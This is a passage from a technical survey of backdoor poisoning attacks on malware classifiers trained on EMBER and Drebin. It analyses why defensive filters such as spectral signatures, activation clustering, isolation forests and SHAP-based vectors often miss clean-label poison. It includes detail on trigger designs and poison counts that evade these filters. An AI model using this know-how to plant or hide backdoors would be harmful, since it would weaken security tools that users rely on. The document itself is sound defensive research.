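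| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9,999 |
| One file in 300,000 | 548 | 299,999 |

A file's squared distance from the class mean, summed over all 2,381 columns, averages 2,381. A feature present in only 0.1% of files adds 999 to the squared distance of any file that has it, whether or not the file is poisoned.

Files with such features can be common even when each feature is rare. If a dataset had 1,000 independent features, each present in 0.1% of files, 63% of files would have at least one of them and 26% would have two or more. A filter that measures distance from the mean would then give high scores to a large part of the clean class.

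Long tails cause the opposite problem by shrinking ordinary differences. The file sizes in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 5 million. In a set of 300,000 files, adding one with a value of 8.6 billion, the largest that Connors and Sarkar list for EMBER's general features, raises the standard deviation to about 16 million. A trigger value that was three standard deviations from the mean is now only 0.9 away, while the extreme file is more than 500 away.

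However, spectral signatures depend on how columns vary together, so a rare value in one column does not determine the top direction by itself. In standardised data, a direction of uncorrelated columns has a variance of 1. If *m* columns are perfectly correlated, their shared direction has a variance of *m*. Poisoning correlates the trigger's columns because every poisoned file has all the trigger's values at once.

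Suppose that a trigger covers 17 columns that are unrelated in clean files, and that it moves each one by the same number of clean standard deviations. After standardising, the variance along the trigger's direction is as follows:

| Shift in each trigger column | 6,000 poisons in 300,000 | 30 poisons in 300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 standard deviations | 3.4 | 1.01 |
| 10 standard deviations | 11.6 | 1.16 |
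| 100 standard deviations | 16.9 | 9.0 |

Spectral signatures will find the trigger's direction only if no group of clean columns has a larger shared variance. Four perfectly correlated clean columns have a shared variance of 4, which is more than the 3.4 in the first row. EMBER probably contains much larger groups of related columns, since a big program tends to have more strings, more imported functions and larger sections than a small one. Chance correlations alone would hide the variance of 1.01, because even if all 2,381 columns were independent, a sample of 300,000 files would contain some direction with a variance of about 1.19.

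In the bottom row, standardising helps the defender because it inflates very rare values in poisoned files too. Even 30 poisons can produce a strong common direction if their trigger values are extreme enough. Removing unrelated columns would help further. In a set of 32 columns that includes all 17 trigger columns, the other 15 can have a shared variance of at most 15, less than the 16.9 in the table.

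### Natural groups of benign files

Clean programs also form groups, because versions of the same program resemble one another and programs built with the same compiler or installer are likely to share header values and imports. Severi and colleagues (2020) consider these groups a major obstacle to any defence, because a filter has to distinguish the dense region an attack creates from those that already exist among diverse benign files.

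By the variance formula for a mixed class, a group with a share *q* of the files and its mean at a distance *D* from the rest adds *q*(1 − *q*)*D*² to the variance. A natural group with 10% of the files adds 0.09*D*². Poison with a 2% share at the same distance adds 0.0196*D*², less than a quarter as much. The poisoned files would have to be 2.1 times as far away to add as much variance as the natural group, or 30 times as far away if there were 30 of them in 300,000 files.

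The same quantity determines how much giving a group its own cluster improves the *k*-means objective. With only two clusters, *k*-means will usually separate the natural group and leave the poison among the other files. A size test may then wrongly flag the natural group as poison, because a clean group with 10% of the class falls below the 15% threshold that Chen and colleagues used.

In Tran and colleagues' "pets" experiment, the filter still worked on a merged class of cats and dogs. This is limited evidence that it would work on malware feature vectors, because the filter had two advantages in that experiment: the poisoned samples were mislabeled, and it searched for them in a learned representation. A filter that searches raw features for clean-label poison has neither.

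### Sparse binary vectors

Drebin's binary features avoid the problem of mixed units, but they also limit how far a trigger can move an app in feature space. Severi and colleagues (2020) attacked a linear support vector machine on Drebin with a 30-feature trigger. To keep the apps working, they removed no features and added only hardware components and permissions. At a 2% poisoning rate, the model's average accuracy on triggered malware fell to 42.9%.

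In each trigger column, the mean for the poisoned apps is 1 and the mean for the clean apps is the feature's prevalence. The two means differ by at most 1 in each column. If the poisoned apps are otherwise typical, the squared distance between the group means is therefore at most 30. The lemma behind spectral signatures requires at least 6*σ*²/*ε*. With 2% of the class poisoned, the limit on the variance in any direction becomes

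*σ*² ≤ 30 × 0.02/6 = 0.1.

A permission that half of all apps request has a variance of 0.25, so that column alone violates the condition. Any feature present in 11% to 89% of the clean apps does the same. Tian and colleagues (2023) counted 78 columns present in at least 16% of apps, so a typical dataset probably has dozens of such features.

Since the lemma is only a sufficient condition, the filter may still work. A better guide is to compare the variance that the poison adds along its own direction, *ε*(1 − *ε*) × 30, with the variance that clean features create:

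| Source | Variance along its direction |
| --- | --- |
| 30-feature trigger in 2% of apps | 0.59 |
| 30-feature trigger in 0.1% of apps | 0.03 |
| One permission in half of apps | 0.25 |
| One feature in 4% of apps | 0.04 |
| Four features that occur together in a fifth of apps | 0.64 |
| Twenty features that occur together in a fifth of apps | 3.2 |

If all the clean features were independent, the trigger at 2% would create the direction of greatest variance in the data, and spectral signatures could find it even though the lemma offers no guarantee. The filter is likely to fail because clean features are correlated. For example, an advertising library can add the same components, permissions and network addresses to every app that uses it. Four features that always occur together in a fifth of apps have more combined variance than the trigger.

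With twenty such features, the lemma's condition cannot hold, because it would require at least 64% of the class to be poison and the lemma applies only below 50%. At a poison share of 0.1%, the filter can fail even without a correlated group, because a single feature present in 4% of apps has more variance than the whole trigger.

Standardising makes binary data harder to filter, because so many strings occur in only one app. In a class of 120,000 benign apps, about the number in the 2023 study's training set, a component name that only one app contains adds 119,999 to that app's squared distance from the mean. If 2% of the apps are poisoned and no clean app has any of the 30 trigger features, each of those features adds 49 to a poisoned app's squared distance. The entire trigger then adds 1,470, about one-eightieth of what the single component name adds.

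The top direction is unreliable for the same reason. After standardising, the trigger's 30 columns can have a shared variance of at most 30. Any clean app with more than 30 strings found in no other app creates a direction with a larger variance, because the columns for those strings are identical. The strongest direction in spectral signatures could then reflect a single developer's naming habits.

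### Random cuts

Changing a column's units does not affect an isolation forest. *An Introduction to Isolation Forests* explains that the forest draws each threshold uniformly at random within a column's range, so multiplying every value by 1,000 or standardising the column does not change the chance of any given split of the rows.

The shape of the distribution does matter. Suppose 255 of the 256 files in a subsample have between 0 and 50 registry references and the other has 1,600. A random threshold has a 97% chance of falling above 50, which isolates that file in one cut. With hundreds of long-tailed columns, many clean files will be the most extreme in some column and can have short paths.

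A poisoned file will stand out only if the cuts reach the trigger. A tree built from 256 samples usually stops after eight cuts and adds an estimate for any samples that are still together. If every cut chooses one of *d* columns at random and the trigger covers *k* of them, the chance that an eight-cut path uses at least one trigger column is

1 − (1 − *k*/*d*)<sup>8</sup>.

| Trigger columns | All columns | Chance that eight cuts use the trigger |
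| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 2,381 (EMBER 2018) | 6% |
| 19 | 2,568 (EMBER2024) | 6% |
| 8 | 32 | 90% |
| 17 | 32 | 99.8% |

The trigger sizes of 17 and 19 are the ones that Utomo and colleagues used on the two versions of EMBER.

A forest averages path length over many trees, so these occasional cuts affect the score only as far as they shorten the average path. Suppose that using a trigger column shortens the path by four cuts on average. With the full EMBER vector, about 6% of trees use one, so the average path falls from 10.2 cuts to 10.0 and the anomaly score rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Ordinary variation between clean files could easily hide that difference. With 8 trigger columns among 32, the average path falls to 6.6 cuts and the score rises to 0.64.

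Even a split on a trigger column separates the poisoned file from most clean files only if the threshold falls between the trigger's value and theirs. If the trigger uses a common value, the split leaves the poisoned file among many clean ones, and its path may not get any shorter.

The formula assumes that the algorithm may choose any column at any point, even one in which all the remaining files have the same value. Some implementations skip these columns. The isolation-forest code in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, is in *_iforest.py*. It builds its trees with ExtraTreeRegressor, which keeps drawing columns until it finds one that varies.

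Skipping constant columns makes a cut on the trigger more likely if the trigger columns vary. With 17 trigger columns among 1,000 varying ones, the chance that at least one of eight cuts uses the trigger rises from 6% to 13%. With 500 varying columns, it is 24%. It probably doesn't rise much further near the top of an EMBER tree, because the two histograms alone have 512 columns and most of them are likely to vary in a subsample of 256. Fewer columns vary deeper in the tree, but the trigger columns may also be constant by then.

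The adjustment can also keep trees from cutting on the trigger. If a trigger column has a single value in all clean files, it varies only in subsamples that contain a poisoned file. With 6,000 poisoned files in 300,000, 99% of subsamples contain at least one. With 30, only about one in 40 does, so most trees never cut on that column.

On Drebin, skipping constant columns changes much more, since most of the strings are absent from any given subsample. But many of the varying columns will contain strings found in only one app in the subsample. If each of 256 apps has eight such strings, they account for 2,048 varying columns, compared with 30 for the trigger, so the first cut has at most a 1.4% chance of using the trigger. It is far more likely to isolate one clean app, and apps with many strings of their own will get the shortest paths.

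These odds seem to conflict with *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012), which reports that isolation forests work well on high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant columns. Both can be true if the anomalies in that paper differ from normal samples in enough columns, or by a large enough margin, to outweigh the irrelevant ones. A clean-label poison differs from its original program mainly in the trigger. The long tails of EMBER's other columns also produce strong outliers of their own, not just even background noise.

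Using fewer columns is therefore an obvious thing to try. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* notes that looking for outliers in a lower-dimensional projection filters out noise from the other dimensions, but that the right projection is extraordinarily hard to find because there are so many. There are nearly 10<sup>43</sup> ways to choose 17 of EMBER's 2,381 columns, so a defender cannot search them all and needs a way to guess which ones an attacker would use. The gain can be large. Severi and colleagues (2020) found that an isolation forest run on the full feature space detected only about 1% of the poison on EMBER and none on Drebin, but when run on 32 important EMBER columns, it caught every poisoned file for some triggers.

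## Filtering on hidden layers: missing in boosted trees, weak in malware networks

Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on hidden layers that amplify the trigger. LightGBM builds boosted trees, which have no hidden layers, so a vendor that uses it would need a substitute for those layers. Neural-network malware classifiers do have hidden layers, and two research teams have run activation clustering on them.

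### How boosted trees store a backdoor

Suppose a vendor trains on 300,000 benign files and 300,000 malicious ones, and 6,000 of the benign files carry a trigger. For simplicity, the trigger is a single value that no clean file has. One ordinary feature, such as a count of imported functions, separates most benign files from most malware.

The first tree splits on the ordinary feature because that split reduces the error most. Say the benign-looking branch receives 255,000 benign files and 30,000 malicious ones, and the malware-looking branch receives 45,000 benign and 270,000 malicious. If the attacker picked benign files at random, about 5,100 of the poisoned files are in the benign-looking branch and 900 in the malware-looking branch.

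The tree can now split the malware-looking branch on the trigger, which puts those 900 poisons in a leaf of their own. In the first tree, when the model still gives every file even odds, the usual formula for a leaf's value simplifies to

value = 2 × (malicious − benign)/(malicious + benign).

| Leaf | Benign files | Malicious files | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign-looking | 255,000 | 30,000 | −1.58 |
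| Malware-looking, no trigger | 44,100 | 270,000 | +1.44 |
| Malware-looking, trigger | 900 | 0 | −2.00 |

A malicious file in the malware-looking branch scores +1.44, but adding the trigger changes its score to −2.00. In this tree, the backdoor is just one threshold and one leaf value. Later trees can add more leaves like it.

Splitting the benign-looking branch on the trigger reduces the error very little, because the tree already scores those files as benign. By the usual measure, the same split reduces the error more than 11 times as much in the malware-looking branch, even though that branch contains far fewer poisoned files. A minority of the poisoned files can therefore account for most of what the tree learns about the trigger. This fits the decision by Tian and colleagues (2023) to plant triggers in benign files that are atypical of their class.

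*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), a paper on adding and deleting training data without retraining, reports that adding samples with a trigger to boosted trees raised the attack success rate to 100%, and deleting them brought it back to the clean model's level. A defender who can find the poisoned rows can therefore remove the backdoor by deleting them.

A neural network's activations would make the search for poisoned files easier, but a boosted tree only assigns each file to a leaf and returns that leaf's value. It produces no intermediate numbers that a filter could use to measure distances or find the direction of greatest variance.

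### Substitutes for a hidden layer

A defender can still build a vector from how the trees process each file. The table shows the example tree's results for the four kinds of benign file. The last two columns divide the leaf value into SHAP contributions from the two features.

| Benign files | Number | Leaf value | SHAP, ordinary feature | SHAP, trigger feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, benign-looking | 249,900 | −1.58 | −1.58 | 0.00 |
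| Clean, malware-looking | 44,100 | +1.44 | +1.43 | +0.01 |
| Poisoned, benign-looking | 5,100 | −1.58 | −0.68 | −0.90 |
| Poisoned, malware-looking | 900 | −2.00 | +0.61 | −2.61 |

A leaf-index vector records which leaf a file reaches in each tree. With 100 trees of 31 leaves, as in Anderson and Roth's baseline, each file's vector has 3,100 binary entries, 100 of which are ones. In the example, this vector separates the 900 poisoned files in the trigger leaf but leaves the other 5,100 in the same leaf as 249,900 clean files.

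The vector also discards the leaf values, so a tree that barely affects the verdict counts as much as one that decides it. Suppose ten of the 100 trees each have a leaf that contains all the poisoned files and no others. With 2% of the class poisoned, this adds at most 0.39 to the variance in the poison's direction. If ten other trees all split the clean files into the same two halves, such as large and small programs, that split adds a variance of 5. Spectral signatures would then detect program size instead of the trigger.

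A vector of per-tree scores records each leaf's value but not why the file reached that leaf, so two leaves with the same value become indistinguishable. Clean-label poison creates another problem because it is benign and gets benign scores. In the example, benign files average −1.14. The 900 poisons at −2.00 are closer to that average than the 44,100 clean files at +1.44, so a filter that removed the most distant files would delete those clean files first.

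SHAP vectors look the most promising. They express every feature's contribution in the same unit, the model's raw score, which removes the problem of mixed scales. In the example, they separate all 6,000 poisons from the clean files, including the 5,100 poisons that share a leaf with clean files. The model would have scored those 5,100 as benign even without the trigger, but SHAP still attributes part of their score to it.

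Spectral signatures could still miss the poison in SHAP vectors, because the ordinary feature's contributions have a variance of about 1.15 in the benign class and the trigger's only 0.03. An isolation forest would have a better chance, because the trigger column has a clear gap between clean and poisoned files. A real trigger would be harder to find than this one, because SHAP divides the credit among all the trigger's features. If the trigger used common, benign-leaning values, its contributions would also be much like those of clean files with the same values.

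The last substitute is a surrogate network. The vendor keeps LightGBM as its product but also trains a neural network on the same data and filters on that network's hidden layer. This layer is a learned representation, but it comes from a different model, so it may respond strongly to a trigger that the trees barely use, or weakly to one they rely on. The surrogate is also useful only if the hidden layers of malware networks separate poisoned files from clean ones.

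A limited literature search found no test of leaf-index vectors or clustered SHAP vectors on poisoned malware data. The search did not cover per-tree scores or surrogate networks. In October 2026, Utomo and colleagues attacked LightGBM but ran their filters on 32 standardised input features. Severi and colleagues (2024) used a surrogate decision tree to rank features, not to obtain a hidden layer. They grouped the files by the top-ranked features and judged each group by how badly a retrained model predicted it.

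A backdoored tree model can be detected even though it has no hidden layers. Yang and colleagues tested MNTD, a method that trains one classifier to recognise backdoored versions of another, on boosted trees trained on EMBER. They trained it on 2,304 clean models and 2,304 backdoored ones, then tested it on 128 new models of each kind. The attack used the Combined strategy with a poisoning rate of 4%. MNTD rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 92% of the time. The test made detection easier by supplying MNTD with the list of 35 features an attacker could modify. MNTD also classifies only whole models, so the vendor can't use it to find which files to delete.

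### The claim about representation space

Severi and colleagues (2024) argue that activation clustering and spectral signatures are ineffective outside the model's representation space. They base this on the experiment that Severi and colleagues (2020) ran on EMBER.

The 2020 experiment can't establish the cause because it didn't test any filters on hidden layers for comparison. It attacked a neural network as well as LightGBM, but the filters used 32 input features in both cases. It also replaced *k*-means with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, so it did not test activation clustering in its original form.

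"Ineffective" is also too broad for filtering on input features, since an isolation forest caught every poisoned sample for some triggers on the same 32 columns. In 2020, Severi and colleagues themselves blamed filtering failures on the natural groups of benign files and the small separation that clean-label attacks create.

A direct test would poison one dataset, train one network on it, and run the same filter on both the inputs and the hidden layer. The two experiments below run the filter only on the hidden layer, but they can still show whether having a hidden layer is enough for the filter to work.

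### Activation clustering on an Android network

Yang and colleagues tested activation clustering against Jigsaw Puzzle, their attack that protects a single malware family. They used 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malicious ones, and trained on two-thirds of them. They poisoned 0.1% of the benign training apps, or about 90.

The code that Yang and colleagues used is set to flag a class as suspicious if its smaller cluster has less than 35% of the samples or if its silhouette score is above roughly 0.10 to 0.15. They left out exclusionary reclassification because their poisoned samples have correct labels.

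They trained a clean and a poisoned model for each of three protected families:

| Family and model | Smaller benign cluster | Benign silhouette | Smaller malware cluster | Malware silhouette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobisec, clean | 43% | 0.11 | 4% | 0.36 |
| Mobisec, poisoned | 30% | 0.13 | 4% | 0.34 |
| Leadbolt, clean | 31% | 0.13 | 4% | 0.34 |
| Leadbolt, poisoned | 26% | 0.11 | 4% | 0.34 |
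| Tencentprotect, clean | 32% | 0.12 | 4% | 0.35 |
| Tencentprotect, poisoned | 44% | 0.11 | 4% | 0.34 |

The size test flagged the benign class in two of the three poisoned models, but also in two of the three clean ones. (The paper's text names the flagged clean models as Mobisec and Leadbolt, but its table shows Leadbolt and Tencentprotect.) The silhouette scores are no more useful, since a threshold of 0.10 flags the benign class in all six models and one of 0.15 flags it in none.

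Even the correct flags were probably not caused by the poison. If the filter had isolated all and only the poisoned apps, the smaller cluster would have held 0.1% of the class, not 26% or 30%. In the poisoned Leadbolt model, the smaller cluster contains about 23,500 apps, of which at most 0.4% can be poisoned. Yang and colleagues report only whether each class looks suspicious, so the filter's recall on poisoned apps is unknown.

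The filter flagged the malware class most clearly, although nobody had poisoned it. That class split 4% to 96% in every model, with silhouette scores as high as any that Chen and colleagues found in poisoned image classes. The small cluster has about 400 apps and may be one malware family or a few related ones. Deleting it could make the retrained model worse at detecting that kind of malware. A defender who expects clean-label poison can avoid this mistake by filtering only the benign class, but the filter does no better than guessing there.

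### Activation clustering with 30 and 100 poisons

Tian and colleagues (2023) measured how many poisons the same filter removed. They attacked neural networks on EMBER and Drebin features, using triggers limited to features an attacker could change in a working file. They prepared these triggers without access to the training data. The filter used the size test, and they retrained each network after filtering.

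| | EMBER | Drebin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned files | 30 | 100 |
| Poisons removed | 2 | 0 |
| Benign files removed | 39,343 | 6 |
| Poison recall | 7% | 0% |
| False-removal rate | 13% | below 0.01% |
| Accuracy on triggered malware, before filtering | 0.018% | 0.045% |
| Accuracy on triggered malware, after filtering | 0.008% | 0.038% |
| Overall accuracy, before filtering | 99.29% | 98.29% |
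| Overall accuracy, after filtering | 98.86% | 98.29% |

On EMBER, the filter removed two poisons, although according to the paper's text it found none. Deleting the same number of benign files at random would have removed about four on average. The shortfall could be chance, because random deletion would remove two or fewer about 23% of the time. But the result gives no sign that the filter works better than deleting files at random.

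Filtering also raised the network's error rate by about 60%, from 0.71% to 1.14%, without weakening the backdoor.

On Drebin, the filter removed only six apps from a class of about 120,000, which is harmless but odd. The *k*-means step probably used one of its two centres for a handful of extreme apps. Independent component analysis usually rescales all its components to the same variance, so if a few apps account for most of the variation in one component, separating them can reduce the clustering error more than dividing the rest of the class would.

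### Which explanation fits

Yang and colleagues suggest three causes for their result: the poison kept its correct labels, the selective trigger made poisoned and clean activations more alike, and the classes were diverse. Tian and colleagues speculate more generally that most of the defences they tried suit images, densely organised features or mislabelled poison, and need adapting for malware.

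The evidence for diversity is the most direct. Clean models produced small, distinct clusters in the malware class and uneven splits in the benign class, so natural groups alone can trigger the filter. But diversity explains the false alarms better than the missed poison. In the supplement to the published paper, Yang and colleagues mention diversity only within the malware class, and all the poison was in the benign class.

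Correct labels prevent the defender from using the reclassification test. They may also reduce the separation between clean and poisoned activations, but this is less certain because neither team repeated its attack with wrong labels while keeping everything else the same.

The selective trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues' attack was not selective and the filter missed it too. Yang and colleagues ran a conventional backdoor as a baseline for some other defences but report none for activation clustering, so their results don't show whether selectivity affected this filter.

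The small number of poisons could defeat the filter on its own, though Yang and colleagues do not list it as a cause. By the earlier estimate for *k*-means, 30 poisons among 300,000 files get their own cluster only if they lie about 80 standard deviations from the clean files. The 100 poisons on Drebin would need to lie about 28 standard deviations away, and Yang and colleagues' 90 would need about 25.

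A backdoor can work almost perfectly with a much smaller gap. Suppose benign files and malware each have a bell-shaped spread of the same width along the direction the network uses to tell them apart. At 99.29% accuracy, the two class averages are then about 4.9 standard deviations apart. To reduce accuracy on triggered malware to 0.018%, the trigger has to move it by about 6 standard deviations. If the trigger moves benign files equally far, the gap is still less than a tenth of what *k*-means needs.

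This estimate is only a rough guide because it ignores the rescaling of components and any separation in other directions, but it can be tested. With 6,000 poisons, the gap needed falls to 5.7 standard deviations, which a strong backdoor might reach. Neither team ran activation clustering with that much poison. In a compressed version of EMBER with 2,000 poisons, where the estimated gap needed is still nearly 10 standard deviations, activation clustering also found only six of them.

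The two experiments weaken the claim that these filters failed because they lacked a representation space, since having a hidden layer was not enough in either case. The claim could still be partly right, because a hidden layer might help against larger amounts of poison. Neither team ran spectral signatures on its network, so the claim remains untested for that method.

### Repairing a network through its activations

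Backdoors leave traces in the hidden layers of malware networks. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a four-layer EMBER network, one clean and one backdoored with Severi and colleagues' attack. They scored each neuron by how much removing it reduced the backdoor's effect, then examined the top 20% in each layer. Adding the trigger to malware barely changed these neurons' activations in the clean network but changed them substantially in the backdoored one, where the shift grew from layer to layer.

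This finding is compatible with the failure of activation clustering, because Nguyen and colleagues compared malware with and without the trigger. A filter has to distinguish poisoned benign files from clean ones, and the network classifies both as benign. Nguyen and colleagues also used the trigger, which a defender filtering training data doesn't know, to choose which neurons to examine. In their repair experiments, they poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the training data, far more than in either test of activation clustering.

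PBP uses the shift to repair a finished network without identifying any poisoned file. It relies on batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of the activations that passed through them in training. These stored statistics cover the poisoned files too. The repair has two stages:

1. Train a new network on a small clean dataset, so that it classifies files correctly and also reproduces the backdoored network's stored means and variances. The neurons whose weights receive the strongest training signals become suspects.
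2. Add random noise to the original network's weights and continue training it on the clean data. On alternate passes, reverse the updates to the suspect neurons, which pushes them away from what they had learned.

On EMBER, PBP reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to 15–18%, while five other ways of retraining on clean data left it at 99% or higher. Against the Jigsaw Puzzle attack on Android, PBP reduced the rate from 83–99.9% to 1–13%. However, accuracy on ordinary EMBER files fell from about 99% to 96.5%, so the error rate more than tripled. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to benign files that the repaired network misclassifies as malware.

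In their EMBER figures, Nguyen and colleagues count all triggered malware that passes as benign, including malware that would pass without poisoning. Even a clean network classified almost 90% of malware with their trigger as benign, because the Combined strategy selects values that already favor a benign classification. A perfect filter followed by retraining would therefore have left most of this attack working. PBP reduced the rate to well below the clean network's, which suggests that it also made the network give less weight to benign-looking values. This may partly explain the extra false alarms.

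In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for the repair, although 1% was enough against Jigsaw Puzzle. The defender must know that these files are clean. PBP also cannot repair a LightGBM model, because it has no neurons to retrain and no batch-normalisation layers to compare.

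## Filtering on the features that attribution ranks highest

A vendor whose model has no useful hidden layer can still make filtering easier by discarding columns. An attacker who wants a strong backdoor has good reason to pick features that SHAP ranks highly, so Severi and colleagues (2020) ran three filters on the 32 most important of the 2,351 columns in the first EMBER release.

### The attacks and the filters

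Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 benign files, which made up 1% of the training set and 2% of its benign half. They attacked LightGBM and their four-layer network, and both attacks used only the 17 features that an attacker can change independently without breaking the file.

The experiments used three triggers on each model: a rare-value trigger, the Combined trigger and a low-attribution trigger. The low-attribution trigger uses values that hardly push the clean model towards either class, with preference given to common ones. Like the rare-value trigger, it sets each feature separately, so the combination tends to match no real file.

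For spectral signatures, they computed the top singular vector of the benign files in the 32 columns and removed the 15% of files with the highest scores, which is 45,000 files. Tran and colleagues' rule is to remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned files, so a defender who guessed that number correctly would remove only 9,000.

Severi and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on the same 32 columns in place of activation clustering. Unlike *k*-means, HDBSCAN does not use a fixed number of clusters. They set a minimum cluster size of 3,000 files. They then calculated a silhouette score for each cluster and deleted files from it with a probability that depended on that score.

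With these settings, fewer than 3,000 poisoned files can't form a cluster of their own, however tightly they are packed. And because the deletion is random, the filter may remove only part of a cluster even if every file in it is poisoned.

The isolation forest ran with default settings. Severi and colleagues expected it to flag the poisons because they resemble one another while the clean files are diverse. That reasoning is doubtful, since similar points crowd together and are harder to isolate. A better reason to expect success is that the rare-value and low-attribution triggers put the poisons far from the clean files, and a subsample of 256 files would contain only about five poisons.

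### What the defender had to know

Severi and colleagues assumed that the defender has the poisoned training data, has a small set of clean labelled files, and knows that the attacker will target the most relevant features. A vendor has its own training data, and many vendors also have some trusted internal files. The three filters, as the paper describes them, do not use the clean files.

The third assumption matters most because it determines which columns the filter keeps. A defender who picked 32 columns at random would have about a 79% chance of missing all 17 trigger features.

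Without this assumption, the ranking may miss the trigger even though a poisoned model relies on it, because the ranking adds up attributions over all files and few files carry the trigger. In the earlier worked example of a boosted tree, the trigger's absolute SHAP contributions across the benign class total less than 2% of the ordinary feature's. If the trigger had 17 features, that total would be split among them.

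Tian and colleagues (2023) found a similar result on Drebin. The features in their trigger stayed outside the 100 most benign-leaning features even after poisoning. The top of a ranking therefore mostly contains features that were already important, and a filter that relies on it will miss a trigger built from unimportant ones.

Severi and colleagues do not report how many of the 17 trigger features were among the 32, but the isolation forest's results suggest that at least several were.

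### Results on LightGBM

The paper lists how many files each filter removed, so calculating the removal rates requires the number of benign files. EMBER's training set has 300,000 benign files. The spectral results confirm that figure, because that filter removed 45,000 files, exactly 15% of 300,000.

They are also the best evidence that the paper's count of removed "goodware" includes the poisons, because that count stays within one file of 45,000 whether the filter caught 328 poisons or 962. The table divides the paper's count by 300,000.

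| Trigger | Filter | Poison recall | False-removal rate | Accuracy on triggered malware, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-value | Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 59% → 71% |
| Rare-value | HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 59% → 74% |
| Rare-value | Isolation forest | 100% | 3.7% | 59% → 99% |
| Low-attribution | Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 56% → 67% |
| Low-attribution | HDBSCAN | 56% | 31% | 56% → 71% |
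| Low-attribution | Isolation forest | 100% | 3.8% | 56% → 99% |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 5.5% | 15% | 83% → 79% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 27% | 38% | 83% → 84% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 3.4% | 3.0% | 83% → 84% |

Excluding the poisons from the count lowers the isolation forest's false-removal rate on the first two triggers to 1.8% and 1.9%. The other rates in the table change by less than one percentage point.

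Spectral signatures did about as well as random deletion on the first two triggers. Deleting 15% of the files at random would remove 900 poisoned files on average, usually between 850 and 950. The filter removed 962 for the first trigger and 961 for the second. Poisoned files made up 2% of the benign class before filtering and 1.98% afterwards.

With the Combined trigger, the filter removed only 328 poisoned files, far fewer than random deletion would have. Planting the trigger apparently moved the poisoned files closer to the class average along the direction the filter scored.

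On the first two triggers, HDBSCAN removed poisoned files at 1.8 to 1.9 times the rate at which it removed clean ones. But it also discarded about 100,000 benign files and still left more than 2,000 poisoned files in the training set. Some of the loss may come from the random deletion rule rather than the clustering, but the published counts don't separate the two. On the Combined trigger, it removed clean files at a higher rate than poisoned ones, so poisoned files made up a larger share of the benign class after filtering than before.

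The isolation forest caught every poisoned file with a rare-value or low-attribution trigger. After retraining, the model again detected about 99% of triggered malware. Against the Combined trigger, the filter removed 204 poisoned files, while deleting the same number of files at random would have removed about 179.

### Results on the neural network

The attacks on the network used the same 17 features, but Severi and colleagues chose the trigger values for that model.

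| Trigger | Filter | Poison recall | False-removal rate | Accuracy on triggered malware, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-value | Spectral signatures | 15% | 15% | 41% → 64% |
| Rare-value | HDBSCAN | 51% | 46% | 41% → 35% |
| Rare-value | Isolation forest | 100% | 4.8% | 41% → 99.99% |
| Low-attribution | Spectral signatures | 15% | 15% | 83% → 86% |
| Low-attribution | HDBSCAN | 42% | 42% | 83% → 59% |
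| Low-attribution | Isolation forest | 100% | 5.1% | 83% → 99.99% |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 15% | 15% | 85% → 97% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 27% | 40% | 85% → 90% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 2.9% | 4.4% | 85% → 80% |

The isolation forest again caught all the poison in the first two attacks, with a false-removal rate of about 3%, excluding the poisons. On the Combined trigger, it did worse than random deletion. HDBSCAN lost most of the small advantage it had on LightGBM.

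The spectral filter removed 906 poisons in the rare-value attack, 906 in the low-attribution attack and 904 in the Combined attack. These nearly equal counts suggest that the trigger had little effect on the scores, because the three attacks used different triggers and should otherwise have produced different counts.

A likely explanation is that the columns kept their raw units. The paper mentions no rescaling before the singular value decomposition, and in raw data the column with the largest values determines the top direction. If that column had been part of the trigger, every poisoned file would have had the same value in it, and the filter would have removed nearly all of the poisons or nearly none. The recall of 15% suggests that the trigger did not include that column. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about how well spectral signatures would work on 32 properly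 scaled features.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues conclude in their slides on the experiment, *Poisoning static malware classification*, that no defence they tested consistently found all the backdoors. This fairly summarises the two tables, but they tested adapted versions of two of the three filters.

### The same forest on all the features

Severi and colleagues also ran the isolation forest without selecting features first. It detected about 1% of the poison on EMBER, none on Drebin, and 12.5% on Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each.

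The EMBER result is the most useful of the three because the paper also tests the forest on a reduced version of the same data. The paper does not specify which trigger produced the recall of about 1% on the full data, but it contrasts that figure with attacks in which the forest caught every poisoned sample on the reduced data. If the 1% comes from those same attacks, discarding 2,319 columns raised recall from about 1% to 100%.

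The other two results, on Drebin and Contagio, are harder to interpret because Severi and colleagues used only the Combined strategy, which had also defeated the forest on 32 EMBER features. Too many columns may have contributed to the failure on Drebin, but the trigger alone could explain it.

The number of columns is probably not the main problem on the PDF files. The trigger covered 30 of the 135 features, so by the earlier random-split formula, about 87% of eight-cut paths would use at least one of them. The forest still missed seven-eighths of the poison, which would happen if the trigger values were common.

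None of the three full-space results includes a false-removal rate. A recall of 12.5% would be good if the forest removed 1% of the clean files but useless if it removed 15%.

For rare-value triggers on EMBER, poisoned and clean samples separate in the 32 columns, which are original features, without transforming them or training a network to amplify the trigger. The separation is obscured when the other columns are included. Severi and colleagues, however, read these results as support for Tran and colleagues' finding that poisoned and clean samples do not separate well enough in the original features.

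With fewer columns, the forest's random cuts land on the trigger's features more often, and fewer clean files look extreme because of an unrelated column. Neither change helps if the trigger's values are ordinary, which is why the forest could go from perfect recall to chance level on the same 32 columns.

Severi and colleagues report no results for spectral signatures or HDBSCAN on the full feature space, so it is unknown whether selecting features helped those filters. They also did not try 32 randomly chosen features, or 10 or 100 important ones.

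### An isolation forest against 30 and 100 poisons

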